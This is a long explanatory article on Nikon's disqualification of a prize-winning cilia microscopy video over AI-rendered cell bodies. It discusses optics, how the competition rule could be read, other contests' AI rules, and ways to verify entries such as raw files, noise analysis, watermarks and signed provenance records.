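Failing the check is strong evidence against the image if the microscopist's model of the optics is correct, but passing is much weaker evidence for it. All three answers to the toy example pass perfectly, even though two of them must be wrong. The check can detect where the software's output departs from the data, but it cannot detect details the software invented where there were no data.

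We can use this check to reason about the apparent nuclei even though nobody outside the review has been able to run it. A real nucleus in these cells is 40 to 50 times as long as the ordinary resolution limit, so the optics blur its edge slightly without changing its apparent size. If the greyscale recording had clearly shown nuclei, output with nuclei a tenth of the proper length relative to the cilia would fail the check badly.

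If the blue bodies beneath the cilia are supposed to be nuclei, their size came from the software and not from the child's cells. Either the rendering step replaced nuclei that were visible in the recording, or it added them where the recording did not show them clearly. The second possibility is plausible because unstained nuclei have little contrast, and a 100X objective focused on the cilia would blur much of the cell below. Both kinds of error differ from the familiar super-resolution mistake, in which software gets detail wrong at the limit of what the lens can resolve.

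### The line between transforming and generating

Mill and colleagues did not object to processing in general. They wrote that every entry in the competition undergoes some, and placed the line "between transforming what was recorded and generating what was not". Mill's call for signatures lists denoising, segmentation, unmixing and reconstruction as work that AI already does in their field. (Unmixing separates the light from dyes whose colours overlap.)

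AI that analyses a recording without producing a picture raises fewer problems. The Medical Research Foundation's *Using AI in the diagnosis of Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* describes a £263,793 project led by Mathieu Bottier at Guy's and St Thomas' in London. Bottier has already built a tool that diagnoses PCD from electron microscope images and outperforms experts in challenging cases. He now plans to build models that classify how cilia beat in high-speed video, using measures such as their speed and how far their tips travel. These models can be wrong, but a specialist can check their classifications against the video, provided software hasn't redrawn it.

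For processing that does produce a picture, a fairly good way to apply the letter's distinction is to imagine a different specimen. Suppose the nucleus had been twice as wide. If the finished picture would also have shown it twice as wide, the recording still controls that part of the picture. Otherwise, the software has generated it.

Contrast adjustment is clearly enhancement. The software might turn a brightness of 50 into black and 150 into white, and spread the values between them evenly. Each pixel in the output depends on the same pixel in the recording, so a nucleus that is wider in the recording is also wider in the output. The adjustment cannot add a nucleus, although a careless one can hide real structure because everything darker than 50 turns black.

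False colour is also acceptable, as long as the rule for assigning it is consistent. It can still mislead because of colour conventions, as with the blue bodies here. Colouring an unstained recording also requires someone to decide where each structure begins and ends. A mistake there mislabels a real shape, which is a serious error in a scientific picture but different from inventing the shape.

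Denoising is the first hard case. Traditionally, several frames are averaged, which reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of their number, so 16 frames cut it to a quarter. That works poorly on cilia. At 500 frames per second, 16 frames cover nearly two-thirds of a 20 Hz beat, so the average is a blur. Neural networks are attractive because they can reduce noise without blurring the motion. *Fast and Long‐Term Super‐Resolution Imaging of Endoplasmic Reticulum Nano‐structural Dynamics* (Rahm, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) applied one to a network of membranes that constantly changes shape inside living cells.

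How much such a network transforms and how much it generates depends on the noise. Take a single pixel with no blur, a recorded brightness y and an expected brightness m. Minimising (y − x)² + λ(x − m)² gives

x = (y + λm) / (1 + λ)

The best λ is the square of the noise divided by the square of the specimen's natural variation. If the noise is half as large as the variation, λ is 0.25, and the result is 80% recording and 20% expectation. If the noise is three times as large, λ is 9, and the result is 10% recording and 90% expectation. Neural denoisers are far more complicated than this formula, but the same trade-off applies to them. A program can faithfully clean the bright part of a frame and, on the same setting, largely generate the dark part.

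A rule that permitted "denoising" by name would therefore permit some generation. The letter's distinction is still useful, but it applies more naturally to regions of a picture than to brands of software.

Learned super-resolution goes further, because it is meant to add detail that a single frame does not contain. Its output may be very good if the new specimen closely resembles those the network was trained on, but it is still a guess wherever the optics removed the detail. Cilia are difficult because each is close to the resolution limit in width and dozens can overlap. When two merge into one smear, the network must output one cilium or two, and either may be consistent with the recording. It seems fair to call this enhancement if someone has tested the network against a slower, independent method on the same kind of specimen, and generation otherwise.

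Frame interpolation software computes new frames between two recorded ones to make motion look smoother, much as learned super-resolution computes new pixels within a frame. With 25 recorded frames per beat, the cilium moves only a little between frames, so the computed frames are unlikely to be far wrong. With too few recorded frames, they can be completely wrong.

If a cilium beats at 20 Hz and a camera records 30 frames per second, the cilium completes two-thirds of a beat between frames. That leaves it in the same position as moving one-third of a beat backwards. Software that interpolated frames by assuming the shorter movement would show the cilium beating smoothly at 10 Hz, half its true frequency, with its stroke reversed. The film would still contain every recorded frame, but it would misrepresent the beat, which is what specialists use it to judge. There is no evidence that Xu interpolated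 frames, but his recording rate is not public, so nobody can rule it out from the video alone.

The letter's wording fits virtual staining worst. A researcher photographs unstained cells, stains them, photographs them again, and trains a network to predict the stained image from the unstained one. The network can then colour the nuclei in images of new, unstained cells. No camera recorded that colour, so on a literal reading the software has generated it. But the unstained image often contains faint traces of the nucleus, and a wider nucleus would usually give a wider patch of blue. Researchers can also easily test the method by staining some of the new cells afterwards and comparing the result with the prediction.

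Xu's rendering is at best an informal kind of virtual staining, in which software took a label-free recording and coloured the cell bodies as a viewer would expect to see them. Virtual staining is useful because it shows nuclei at their true positions and sizes, but the cell bodies in the video do not have the proportions of real ones.

Drawing cell bodies where the microscope resolved nothing is generating an image rather than enhancing a recording. The recording would have been the same whether the cell was wide or narrow, so the drawing cannot depend on the cell's actual width. In the formula, as λ becomes very large, the recording stops affecting the output and R alone determines it. Such a drawing is acceptable in a textbook, where readers know that an illustrator has filled in the cell, but the caption here presented it as a child's airway.

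Much of the trouble with Nikon's first defence of the award was that it offered only two categories, enhancement and generation from scratch, and Xu's own account fits neither. Software can start with a genuine recording, leave part of it recognisable and generate the rest, and the result is harder for a judge to spot than an image made from nothing. In Khedkar's report, Melanie White asked researchers to be open about the *extent* to which they use AI. Asking entrants about extent is better than asking whether they used AI at all, because someone who cleaned up a noisy frame and someone who used AI to generate the cells would both answer yes to the second question.

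## What the rule on AI prohibited

Nikon's rule on AI for the 2026 video competition was that "AI generated videos are not permitted". The same sentence reserves Nikon's right to ask for the original video. Nikon first decided that the winning video complied and then decided that it didn't, so the rule was evidently not clear enough for this case, although Mill and colleagues quoted the full sentence in their *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* and called the rules clear.

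The rule is hard to apply to Xu's video because it covers only whole videos. Xu says a microscope recorded one part of his video and software rendered another.

### The wording of the rules

Nikon's 2026 rules for still images contain almost the same sentence, with "images" in place of "videos". They also require entrants to take their images with a light microscope and use a microscope objective "in all work". One of the four acceptable file formats is .psd, Photoshop's working format, so Nikon presumably expects some entrants to edit their images.

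Nikon did not define "AI generated" in these rules, list the kinds of processing it permits, or require entrants to disclose their use of AI. The entry form asks for the type, make and model of the equipment and a description of each image. Nikon can request other information, but the rules don't mention software or processing steps. If the video form was similar, Xu could have left any use of AI off the form without breaking an explicit disclosure rule. Melanie White's criticism of undisclosed AI would still be fair as a point about scientific practice, but not about compliance.

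Nikon published two slightly different versions of the 2026 still-image rules. One voids submissions "generated by AI, script, macro or other automated means", and the other omits "AI" from the same sentence. Nikon was probably trying to stop automated bulk entries, because the sentence comes directly after the limit of three images per entrant, and people use scripts and macros to fill in forms automatically. The first version could be read as banning any use of AI, but it is weak evidence about whether the rules allowed AI rendering.

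Noticebard reproduced an older set of guidelines for the video competition, which limited videos to 60 seconds and banned sound and "any graphics of any kind". Nikon presumably had titles, arrows and logos in mind, but the literal wording would also cover a cell body drawn by a computer, with or without AI. If Nikon kept this ban for 2026, it had a second possible ground for disqualifying Xu, but it cited only the rules on generative AI.

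Nikon does not expect raw footage. It accepts videos made with any light-microscopy technique, including deconvolution, according to its description of the competition, which the library of the Colorado medical campus CU Anschutz repeats. Deconvolution is a calculation that reverses some of the blur from the optics, so its output is a computed image. Reading the AI rule as a ban on all computed images would therefore contradict the competition's own terms.

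### The narrow and broad readings

Nikon's first interpretation was narrow. In the passage that Khedkar quoted, it described Xu's use of AI as "enhancement of microscopy-generated source data, not for image generation from scratch". The argument behind this seems to be:

1. The rule prohibits AI-generated videos.
2. A video is AI-generated only if AI made the whole of it, with no recording underneath.
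3. Xu's video had a recording underneath.
4. Therefore, the rule does not prohibit Xu's video.

The broad reading starts from the same rule but defines an AI-generated video differently:

1. The rule prohibits AI-generated videos.
2. A video is AI-generated if AI generated any substantial part of what it shows.
3. AI generated the cell bodies in Xu's video, and they are a substantial part of what it shows.
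4. Therefore, the rule prohibits Xu's video.

Both arguments are valid, so the dispute is about their second and third premises. The third premise of each is a factual claim, and the broad argument's is easier to establish. Xu said that the regions beneath the cilia were rendered. He could object that his software only marked out shapes already in the recording, but that would not explain why the cilia appear ten times longer than the apparent nuclei. The narrow argument depends on a greyscale recording that nobody outside the review has been able to examine. Robert Hirst, who believes that AI generated the video, would presumably reject that argument.

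The broad reading is also easier for an organiser to apply. It would let Nikon disqualify the entry for the cell bodies alone, without finding out whether the cilia were real.

The real disagreement is over the second premise, and the six words alone do not settle it. "AI generated" describes the video as a whole, which favours the narrow reading. Nikon could easily have written a ban on videos containing any generated material if it had wanted one. Courts also often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which here is Nikon.

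But in ordinary usage, a video could be called AI-generated even though the software started from a recording. People call a memoir ghostwritten even when the ghostwriter worked from hours of interviews with its subject.

The narrow reading would also allow entries that Nikon can't have wanted, which seems to me the decisive objection to it as Nikon first stated it. If an entrant filmed a grey smear through a microscope, gave one frame to a video generator, and asked it for a diseased airway, the result would comply because the generator did not start from scratch. Yet almost everything a viewer saw would be invented. This loophole would be easy to use. A defender of the narrow reading could sensibly close it by requiring the recording to contribute a good deal to the finished video, but would then have to give up the second premise and decide how much generated content is too much.

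The broad reading also has a weakness, because the word "substantial" appears nowhere in the rule. The reading would cover far too much without that word, since a neural denoiser partly generates the darkest areas of a frame, but including it means somebody has to decide what counts as substantial. Area is a poor measure, because software could replace a blank background across half the frame without misleading anyone, while a single false nucleus covering 1% of the frame might change what the video appears to show. A better test is whether the generated part affects what a viewer would learn about the specimen, as the cell bodies in the winning video clearly do.

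### Purpose and fairness

Nikon's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the competition as one for images "TAKEN THROUGH THE MICROSCOPE". Nikon uses almost the same phrase for the videos on its home page. This favours the broad reading, because a cell body drawn by software did not come through a microscope, even if the cilia above it did.

Artistic licence is the best defence of Xu's entry, but the entry's medical caption makes it a particularly weak one. Small World has never been purely scientific. In its October statement, Nikon wrote that the competitions celebrate imaging "both scientific and artistic in nature", and the judges score visual impact, so an entrant might reasonably conclude that some artistic licence was acceptable. But the judges also score informational content, and an artist can choose the specimen, lighting, framing and colours without adding anatomy.

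The narrow reading would also have been unfair to other entrants. Mill and colleagues argued that Nikon owed all 347 entrants a standard of direct observation. Anyone who took the ban on AI-generated videos at face value would have left a dim or blurred cell body as it was. Under the narrow reading, a competitor could have replaced it with a sharp one and gained marks for visual impact and perhaps technical proficiency.

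The broad reading is harder to reconcile with fairness to Xu. He acknowledged using AI tools but said he had believed he was within the competition's limits, according to *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use*. The best evidence that this belief was reasonable is that Nikon, which wrote the rule and could be expected to understand it at least as well as an entrant, initially agreed with him.

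That is a good reason not to accuse Xu of deliberately breaking the rule, but it doesn't justify leaving him in first place. An entrant who breaks a confusing rule by mistake hasn't cheated, but his entry still doesn't comply. Nikon took much the same view when it removed the prize and declined to judge his intent.

In a LinkedIn comment, Xu called his technique "an unsupervised neural-network method" for distinguishing and visualising structures, according to gen-ai.news' *Nikon microscopic video competition winner disqualified for using generative AI* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. "Unsupervised" means that the network learned from data without anyone supplying the correct answers. Programmers can train a network this way to remove noise, separate structures or generate images, so the description does not establish whether he broke the rule.

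### Nikon's change of position

Nikon published no detailed reasoning for its decision and never explained why it abandoned its first interpretation. It had the power to do so if the video rules have the same general terms as the still-image rules. Those terms make Nikon's decisions "final and binding" and allow it to disqualify a submission that it believes fails to conform "in any way whatsoever". They also provide that Nikon does not waive a rule by failing to enforce it, so its earlier approval would not have prevented a later disqualification.

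Which reading it adopted is therefore an inference. There are at least three possibilities:

- Nikon switched to the broad reading and decided that the rendered cell bodies broke the rule.
- Nikon kept the narrow reading but changed its mind about the facts, and concluded that no adequate recording lay beneath the video.
- Nikon decided that any use of a generative AI tool broke the rule, however little it changed.

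The third possibility comes from the ruling, which refers to "rules regarding generative AI", a term that the six-word rule does not contain. "AI generated" describes a finished video, while "generative AI" describes a kind of software, which someone could use merely to reduce noise. Still, Nikon was probably just using a familiar label, so the wording is weak evidence of what the rule prohibited.

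The first possibility is the most likely. Xu had already described the regions beneath the cilia as rendered, so Nikon could have reached that conclusion without learning anything new. Nikon also wrote that the case had shown a need to revisit both its rules and its evaluation procedures. A wholly synthetic video would have broken the rule on any reading, so it would have given Nikon a reason to revisit its procedures but little reason to change the rule's wording. Nikon's refusal to judge Xu's intent also fits the first possibility, although a cautious company might have declined to judge it in any case.

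Some headlines went further than the ruling. TechSpot wrote that the winner lost the title after scientists spotted "telltale signs of AI-generated footage". It attributed the discovery to scientists, but a reader would naturally assume that Nikon had confirmed it. gen-ai.news reported that Nikon had found that Xu used generative AI in post-processing. That is closer to Xu's own account, but Nikon's statement doesn't mention post-processing either. An accurate headline would be "Nikon disqualifies video under its rules on generative AI". On the broad reading of those rules, Nikon could have disqualified the video even if every cilium in it was real.

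### How other competitions word their rules

The most useful comparison is with a film and photo contest run by another part of Nikon, Nikon Corporation in Japan. The contest's *Short Film Competition Entry Guideline* for the 2024–25 edition prohibits videos and images "generated by AI" but permits AI-based editing of footage that the entrant shot.

Xu could use this to argue that Nikon itself distinguishes generating from editing, and that he only edited. But the six-word rule for microscope videos lacks the second sentence, so one could equally argue that Nikon Instruments chose not to grant that permission. Neither argument is strong, because the still-image rules also state that the competition has no association with other Nikon companies. Even the longer wording doesn't settle the case of an entrant who tells an AI editor to draw new cells into real footage, because that is both editing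 and generating.

The British camera retailer LCE Group addresses that case directly. Its *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy* covers pictures made "wholly or substantially" with generative AI and pictures altered to introduce "synthetic content not captured by a camera". It permits ordinary adjustments such as cropping and colour correction. The "wholly or substantially" part resembles the broad reading, and the part on altered pictures is stricter because it sets no minimum amount of synthetic content.

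By contrast, the Scottish Nature Photography Awards' *Video rules* for 2025 permit basic enhancements and effects, provided that the video is "a true representation of the subject matter". This condition applies to the result, whatever tool the entrant used.

| Competition | What the rule excludes | What it expressly permits | Probable result for the cilia video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small World in Motion, 2026 | "AI generated videos" | Nothing in the AI rule itself | Depends on the reading |
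| Nikon's short film contest, 2024–25 | Videos and images "generated by AI" | AI-based editing of the entrant's own footage | Unclear, but better for Xu |
| LCE Group's photography competition | Work made "wholly or substantially" with generative AI; added synthetic content | Exposure and colour changes, cropping, removal of dust and blemishes | Excluded |
| Scottish Nature Video Award, 2025 | Videos that misrepresent the subject | Basic enhancements and effects | Excluded |

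The Scottish test would have made Nikon's decision much easier because Nikon would not have needed to classify Xu's software. The cells' proportions are wrong whether a neural network generated the cells or a person drew them. But the test only works if the judges know what the subject should look like.

World Press Photo, the best-known of these organisers, defines a photograph as something that captures light, so it does not count AI-generated images as photographs, according to *World Press Photo bans AI generated images tightens editing rules*. For its 2026 contest, it also listed the editing and camera tools that entrants may use. Such a list gives entrants more certainty than a six-word ban, but the organiser has to keep updating it as software changes.

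### The case against banning AI by name

On 18 September, two days after Nikon announced Xu's prize, PetaPixel reported that a heavily AI-edited picture had won first place in a state fair's photography competition. Other photographers objected that it had crossed the line into AI-generated art. The summary in gen-ai.news' *Photographers Outraged After Heavily AI-Edited Image Wins State Fair Photo Competition* (2026) reports that the organisers promised new rules for the following year, and mentions no disqualification. It attributes the trouble to rules that organisers wrote without such tools in mind. Nikon had less of an excuse, because its rules already mentioned AI.

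Alvin Greis questioned this approach in Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026), pointing out that "AI modification" covers very different operations. Noise reduction is meant to preserve what the camera recorded, upscaling creates detail that the file lacks, and generative tools can add objects that were never in front of the lens. An organiser banning AI must either ban all of these or explain why some are acceptable.

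Greis argued that if the rule bars entrants from adding anything that changes how viewers perceive the scene, a photographer who pastes in a dramatic sky by hand breaks it as much as one who uses AI. He also argued that "adding information" is an unclear test. Most camera sensors record only one of three colours at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates. He concluded that the same change can be acceptable or not depending on what the photograph should communicate.

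Nikon's rule prohibited AI-generated videos, not all use of AI, and both readings of it would allow noise reduction. Greis is right about blanket bans, but this wasn't one. His point about manual editing also has less force here, because the still-image rules separately require a light microscope, which would also exclude a hand-drawn nucleus. There is a practical reason to single out generative AI, too, because it makes convincing biological structures remarkably easy to create, as Mill and colleagues noted.

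His conclusion does apply to the winning video, and it counts against Xu. The exact shape of a cloud seldom matters in a landscape, but in a video presented as showing a disease of the cilia, the cells and their movement are the information, so software can safely fabricate very little.

### Future rules

Mill and colleagues asked Nikon to specify which processing, reconstruction and AI-assisted methods it will permit in future, and what entrants must declare. In its statement of 9 October, Nikon did not say when it would revise the rules or what would change.

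By 25 November, Nikon had temporarily suspended the 2027 entry portal for still images. In its notice, Nikon said the portal would open soon but gave no reason for the suspension, which may be unrelated to the case.

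## How a competition can check an entry

Nikon's rules ban AI-generated videos and let the company request the original video for verification. Nikon has not disclosed whether it requested Xu's original video, either before the award or during the review.

### What Nikon is known to have checked

Nikon made some checks before the award. Its employees attend the judging mainly to make sure that entries are eligible and follow the rules, according to Nikon's answers to common questions, and winners sign an affidavit. Nikon mentioned an "initial vetting" in its LinkedIn note, which Slashdot reproduced. This vetting could have involved anything from a form describing the microscope to a folder of raw frames.

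Nikon had plenty of time to ask about the entry, since it announced the results 104 days after judging ended on 4 June. In the still-image competition, Nikon planned to notify potential winners around 1 August, about eleven weeks before announcing the results, and gave them seven days to return a signed certificate of eligibility. But a signature is a weak check in a case like this one, because an entrant who honestly misreads a rule will still sign. Xu said he had believed he was following the rules.

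Only slightly more is known about what material Nikon had after the award. Nikon acknowledged receiving technical documentation from Xu. The ruling of 9 October also mentions "supporting materials", and a Nikon spokesperson told Khedkar about "related materials provided by the winner". None of these phrases clearly includes the original footage. Even a detailed and honest written description of the processing does not let a reviewer compare the film with the recording.

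In her call for signatures, Mill wrote that the award "reflects poorly on Nikon's judging and verification process". That seems fair as a comment on the result. But Nikon may have failed to request the footage, or may have received it and misjudged it, and these failures need different remedies.

### Original files and metadata

The most useful check is to compare the entry with the file the camera saved. The file usually comes with metadata, such as the camera model, exposure time and date (called EXIF data in ordinary photography). Microscope software often saves an equivalent, which may include the objective and the pixel size.

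This check alone can be enough for organisers to cancel an award, as happened at a photography contest in Nanfeng county, China. In November 2024, the organisers selected a picture of people harvesting fruit. Photographers objected that the faces and fruit were badly out of proportion, one woman's fingers were malformed, and two extra fingers appeared on a tangerine. The organisers cancelled the award in April 2025, the Chinese news outlet The Paper reported in July 2026.

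In their notice, the organizers called the picture only a suspected AI image. They relied on the entrant's failure to supply original material and on rules that required him to take the picture in the county and submit it with complete EXIF data, so they did not have to prove that AI had made it. They also cancelled the selection of all his other entries and left the vacant places unfilled.

As with the cilia and nuclei, viewers objected that the faces and fruit had an impossible ratio of sizes. Such a ratio is good evidence that a picture is wrong, but it doesn't show which tool made the picture.

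A reviewer would need more than one file to check a cilia video. Mill and colleagues asked Nikon to publish much of this material, but competition organizers could also examine it privately before giving an award.

| Material | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed frames | Whether the microscope recorded cilia and cell bodies where the film shows them | A skilled forger can simulate them |
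| Frame rate and the time of each frame | The true beat frequency; missing or added frames | Anyone can edit metadata |
| Pixel size at the specimen | The true length of cilia and nuclei | Wrong if the software had the wrong objective selected |
| Sample record | The source of the cells, the diagnosis, any dye or drug | Does not by itself tie the cells to a particular file |
| Processing log and intermediate files | The step at which each structure first appeared | Some AI tools give a different result each time |

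Pixel size would have been particularly helpful here. Many scientific cameras have pixels 6.5 µm wide. Behind a 100X objective, with no other magnification, each pixel covers 0.065 µm of the specimen, so a 7 µm cilium is about 108 pixels long and a 9 µm nucleus is about 138 pixels across. If the cilia in the finished film are ten times longer than the apparent nuclei, an apparent nucleus beneath a 108-pixel cilium would be about 11 pixels across instead of 138. A reviewer with the original frames could measure both in a few minutes.

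The competition can use the frame times to check the motion in a similar way. At 500 frames per second, the frames should be 2 milliseconds apart, and a two-second recording should contain 1,000 of them. If the entrant submits 300 frames and a film that shows 1,000 different positions of the cilia, software generated the rest. The files are also small enough to send. A frame of 512 by 512 pixels takes up about half a megabyte at 16 bits per pixel, so the whole recording would be about half a gigabyte.

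Reviewers can also test whether the frames came from a camera by measuring their noise. Light arrives in separate photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies randomly. If the average is N, the typical variation is the square root of N:

- at 100 photons, the variation is 10, or 10% of the signal;
- at 400 photons, it is 20, or 5% of the signal.

In footage from a real camera, the square of the random variation in a pixel's brightness between frames rises in proportion to its average brightness. A reviewer can plot one against the other for parts of the picture that do not move. The result should be roughly a straight line, with a small offset caused by the electronics. Each sensor also has its own flaws, such as pixels that are always slightly too bright, which should appear in the same places in any other recording from the same camera. There is no reason to expect either pattern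 in a generated film unless somebody added it.

A forger could simulate a recording, however. In the equation for image formation, y = Hx + n, it is hard to recover the specimen x from the image y but easy to calculate y from x. The forger could draw an imaginary specimen, blur it as the optics would (H), add the right amount of noise (n), and save the result with plausible metadata. This takes some knowledge of optics, which entrants to a microscopy competition are likely to have.

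The best defence is probably to ask for material that a genuine entrant already has and a forger would have to make specially, such as the frames before and after the chosen clip, other areas of the same slide, and an image of a calibration ruler. Diagnosis requires footage of several areas of a sample, so someone who filmed a patient's cells might well have several recordings, and the reviewer could ask for one at random.

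To check Xu's video, a reviewer would need the camera frames as well as the greyscale sequence, because the microscope system had already reconstructed the greyscale images.

None of these files would establish that the child had PCD. Nikon would need confirmation from the clinic that supplied the cells. The clinic could give the diagnosis and the sample date without naming the child.

Honest entrants also lose files, especially when a film is several years old. Under LCE Group's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy*, failing to produce the originals does not automatically indicate AI use, but it can affect eligibility. Because ordinary editing can remove metadata, the policy tells reviewers to check whether it is consistent, not just whether it is present.

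### Review by specialists

A specialist can check an entry without any files from the entrant by comparing the footage with what is known about the subject. Robert Hirst did this when he rejected the winning video on sight. None of the four judges listed airway cilia among their interests, so his reaction is a good reason to show a finalist's film to someone in the relevant field before announcing the result.

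Non-specialists can spot some errors. In July 2026, a picture of three laughing sanitation workers won first prize in a public photography contest in Hohhot, in northern China. An internet user noticed that the writing on two of the workers' vests was gibberish. The organiser confirmed that AI had generated the picture, revoked the prize and suspended the contest, which ran every two months, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026).

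Anyone who reads Chinese could have spotted that mistake. Microscope videos rarely contain writing, and very few people know how long the nucleus of an airway cell should be. A competition that relies on its audience to find errors will catch them much less reliably in microscopy than in street photography, and will catch them after the award, when correcting the record is harder.

A specialist's main limitation is that strange pictures can be real. In 2024, the photographer Miles Astray entered a photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a photography competition. It showed a flamingo that seemed headless because it had tucked its head out of sight to scratch itself. The picture won third place from the jury and also won the public vote. Astray then revealed that it was a real photograph, and the organisers disqualified him.

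The judges had little reason to look for a real bird in a category for AI images, so the case is not a fair test of how well people recognise photographs. But it shows that anatomy can look impossible and still have an ordinary explanation. This matters for PCD, a disease in which cilia are expected to look abnormal. A specialist who finds a film implausible should usually request the recording, and treat the problem as grounds for disqualification only if no real specimen could explain it.

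Experiments also show that people often can't tell fake microscope images from real ones by eye. In a study published in 2024, Jan Hartung and colleagues at Jena University Hospital in Germany used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make artificial microscope images of stained tissue, then asked more than 800 people to tell them from genuine ones. People with no experience of such images were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and those with experience were right about 70% of the time. The researchers needed only a small number of genuine images to train the generator to make convincing fakes.

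An accuracy of 70% is too low for a competition to disqualify anyone on one expert's impression. Adding more experts helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because a picture that convinces one microscopist will tend to convince the others. If four judges each missed 30% of fakes independently, all four would miss the same fake less than 1% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081), but the actual rate would be higher.

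Participants in the experiment saw still pictures, whereas this entry was a video, which gives a viewer more chances to notice a fault, such as a cilium that appears from nowhere. "Experience" with tissue pictures is also a much lower standard than twenty years of diagnosing one disease. But image generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so the same test would probably be harder today.

Specialists are more reliable when they answer narrow questions than when they guess whether AI was involved. Nikon could have asked a specialist whether the cells had the right shape, whether the cilia and nuclei were in proportion, and whether each cilium stayed attached at the same place. The answers would have been useful even if the specialist didn't know how image generators work, and they would also have covered errors made by hand.

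### Automated detection

Software for detecting AI images comes in two main types. One is a classifier, a program trained on real and generated pictures to find statistical differences between them. The other looks for a watermark that a company's AI tools add to their output.

A competition can easily run a classifier on every entry, but even a low error rate can produce many false positives. Suppose 7 of the 347 entrants each submitted one generated video and the other 340 each submitted one real video. A classifier that catches 90% of generated videos and wrongly flags 5% of real ones would flag about 6 generated videos and 17 real ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged videos would be real.

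Testing only the finalists reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. If all five finalists were genuine, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These error rates are invented for the example, and the real ones could easily be worse for microscopy. A classifier trained on everyday photographs would have few images of cilia in its training data. Denoising and deconvolution can also leave a picture unusually smooth, and a classifier might mistake that smoothness for a sign of AI generation.

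SynthID, the watermarking system behind Ian Donovan's report, adds a pattern to the pixels that people cannot see but Google's detector can recognise. A camera would not produce that pattern by chance, so a positive result is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score. But it does not show how much of the picture the AI made.

The lens maker Tokina ran into this problem in April 2026, when Reddit users accused the overall winner of its 2025 photo contest of submitting an AI image. The file contained a SynthID watermark, which meant that either Google's image generator had made the whole picture or someone had significantly altered a photograph with a Google editing tool, according to PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026). One Reddit user found a video on the photographer's YouTube page that seemed to show the same place in daylight,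 so he may only have replaced the sky.

Tokina disqualified the picture for breaking the contest's rules but did not say how it broke them. The company promised "additional checkpoints" before future decisions. The judges could have told the two explanations apart by asking for the original file, and PetaPixel noted that another photography site had criticised them for not doing so.

Donovan's result is ambiguous in the same way. If he was right, a Google tool had processed at least part of the file he tested. That would not fit well with Xu's description of an unsupervised neural network, because a network that a laboratory trains itself would not normally add Google's watermark. Xu might also have used a Google tool, or someone might have altered the copy Donovan tested. Nikon could have ruled out an altered copy by running the same test on the file Xu submitted, but it has not said whether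 it did.

A negative SynthID result is very weak evidence that an entry is not AI-generated, because many image generators do not use SynthID and heavy compression or editing can weaken a watermark. LCE Group's policy sensibly treats detection tool results as supporting evidence only.

### Signed provenance records

Detection tries to work out how a suspicious picture was made, while provenance records are meant to document a picture from the moment of capture. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. Its records are called Content Credentials.

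A camera that supports the standard computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public certificate, and compute the hash again to see whether the file has changed. Editing software that supports the standard can add a signed entry for each later change.

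For Xu's video, a complete chain would have started with the camera frames and continued through reconstruction, the AI step and colouring. A reviewer could then have seen the order of the steps and confirmed that no one had swapped the files. The record would not have shown that the cell bodies were accurate. A signature establishes only which device or program signed a file and whether the file has changed since, so a file showing a drawn nucleus can still have a valid signature.

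Nikon's camera division has seen such a system fail. In August 2025, it added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a firmware update. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could get the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. He used its multiple-exposure mode, which combines a new exposure with an image already on the memory card. The camera did not check whether the older image had a signature, and it signed the combined image as authentic. Horshack showed that this worked even with an AI-generated image.

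Nikon suspended the service in September 2025 and revoked the certificates it had issued. This also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong, because a signature can't be trusted once its certificate is revoked. The mathematics of the signature had worked correctly, but there had been a mistake in deciding what the camera should sign. A microscope that computes its images from many exposures would raise the same difficulty, because its software would have to verify that every exposure came from the camera.

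A microscopy competition therefore can't practically require C2PA yet. It is supported mainly by consumer cameras, phones and editing programs, and many laboratories use specialised cameras with software they wrote themselves. Converting or uploading a file can also strip out its credentials, so missing credentials are not evidence of cheating. A competition could accept credentials from entrants who have them and ask the others for ordinary files and logs.

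Laboratories could get part of the benefit without new cameras. An entrant could compute a hash of the raw recording on the day of the experiment and deposit it with the university or a timestamping service. If a competition later asked for the recording, a matching hash would show that the file had not changed since that date. This would stop an entrant from inventing the raw data after critics complained, but it would not show that the file was genuine.

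### A proportionate check of finalists

Checking every entry this thoroughly would be wasteful. If a technician and a subject specialist spent a combined eight hours on each film, they would need 40 hours to check five finalists and 2,776 hours to check one film from each of the 347 entrants.

Checking only the films that attract complaints is a poor system, though it takes even less work. In Fstoppers, Alvin Greis compared such enforcement to a lottery, because the outcome depends on whether outsiders happen to notice something. It also makes each request for files seem like an accusation. If Nikon asked every finalist for the same material, nobody would have reason to feel singled out.

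A competition could start by having entrants name, on the entry form, any software that had added or redrawn structures, and confirm that they had kept the original recording. This takes almost no effort, and it would have alerted the judges in June to Xu's rendering step.

Once the judges had a provisional ranking, Nikon would ask the finalists for their raw frames, pixel size, frame rate, sample details and processing log. The 26 honourable mentions should probably supply their originals too, even if nobody examines them straight away, because a replacement winner needs the same check as the original. One honourable mention moved into the top five when Nikon disqualified Xu.

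A technician would then compare a few frames of each film with the recording, and a specialist in the subject would check the anatomy, the movement and the caption. Finding five specialists is not especially hard for a microscope company, since its customers include many of them. Detection software could help the reviewers decide where to look, but a finalist should not lose a prize because of the software's score alone.

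LCE Group's policy has a reasonable procedure for deciding on an entry. Reviewers weigh all the evidence on the balance of probabilities and classify the entry as verified, indeterminate or likely AI-generated. If it is indeterminate, the organiser can ask for more material or decline it. Entrants can appeal with original files or records of their processing.

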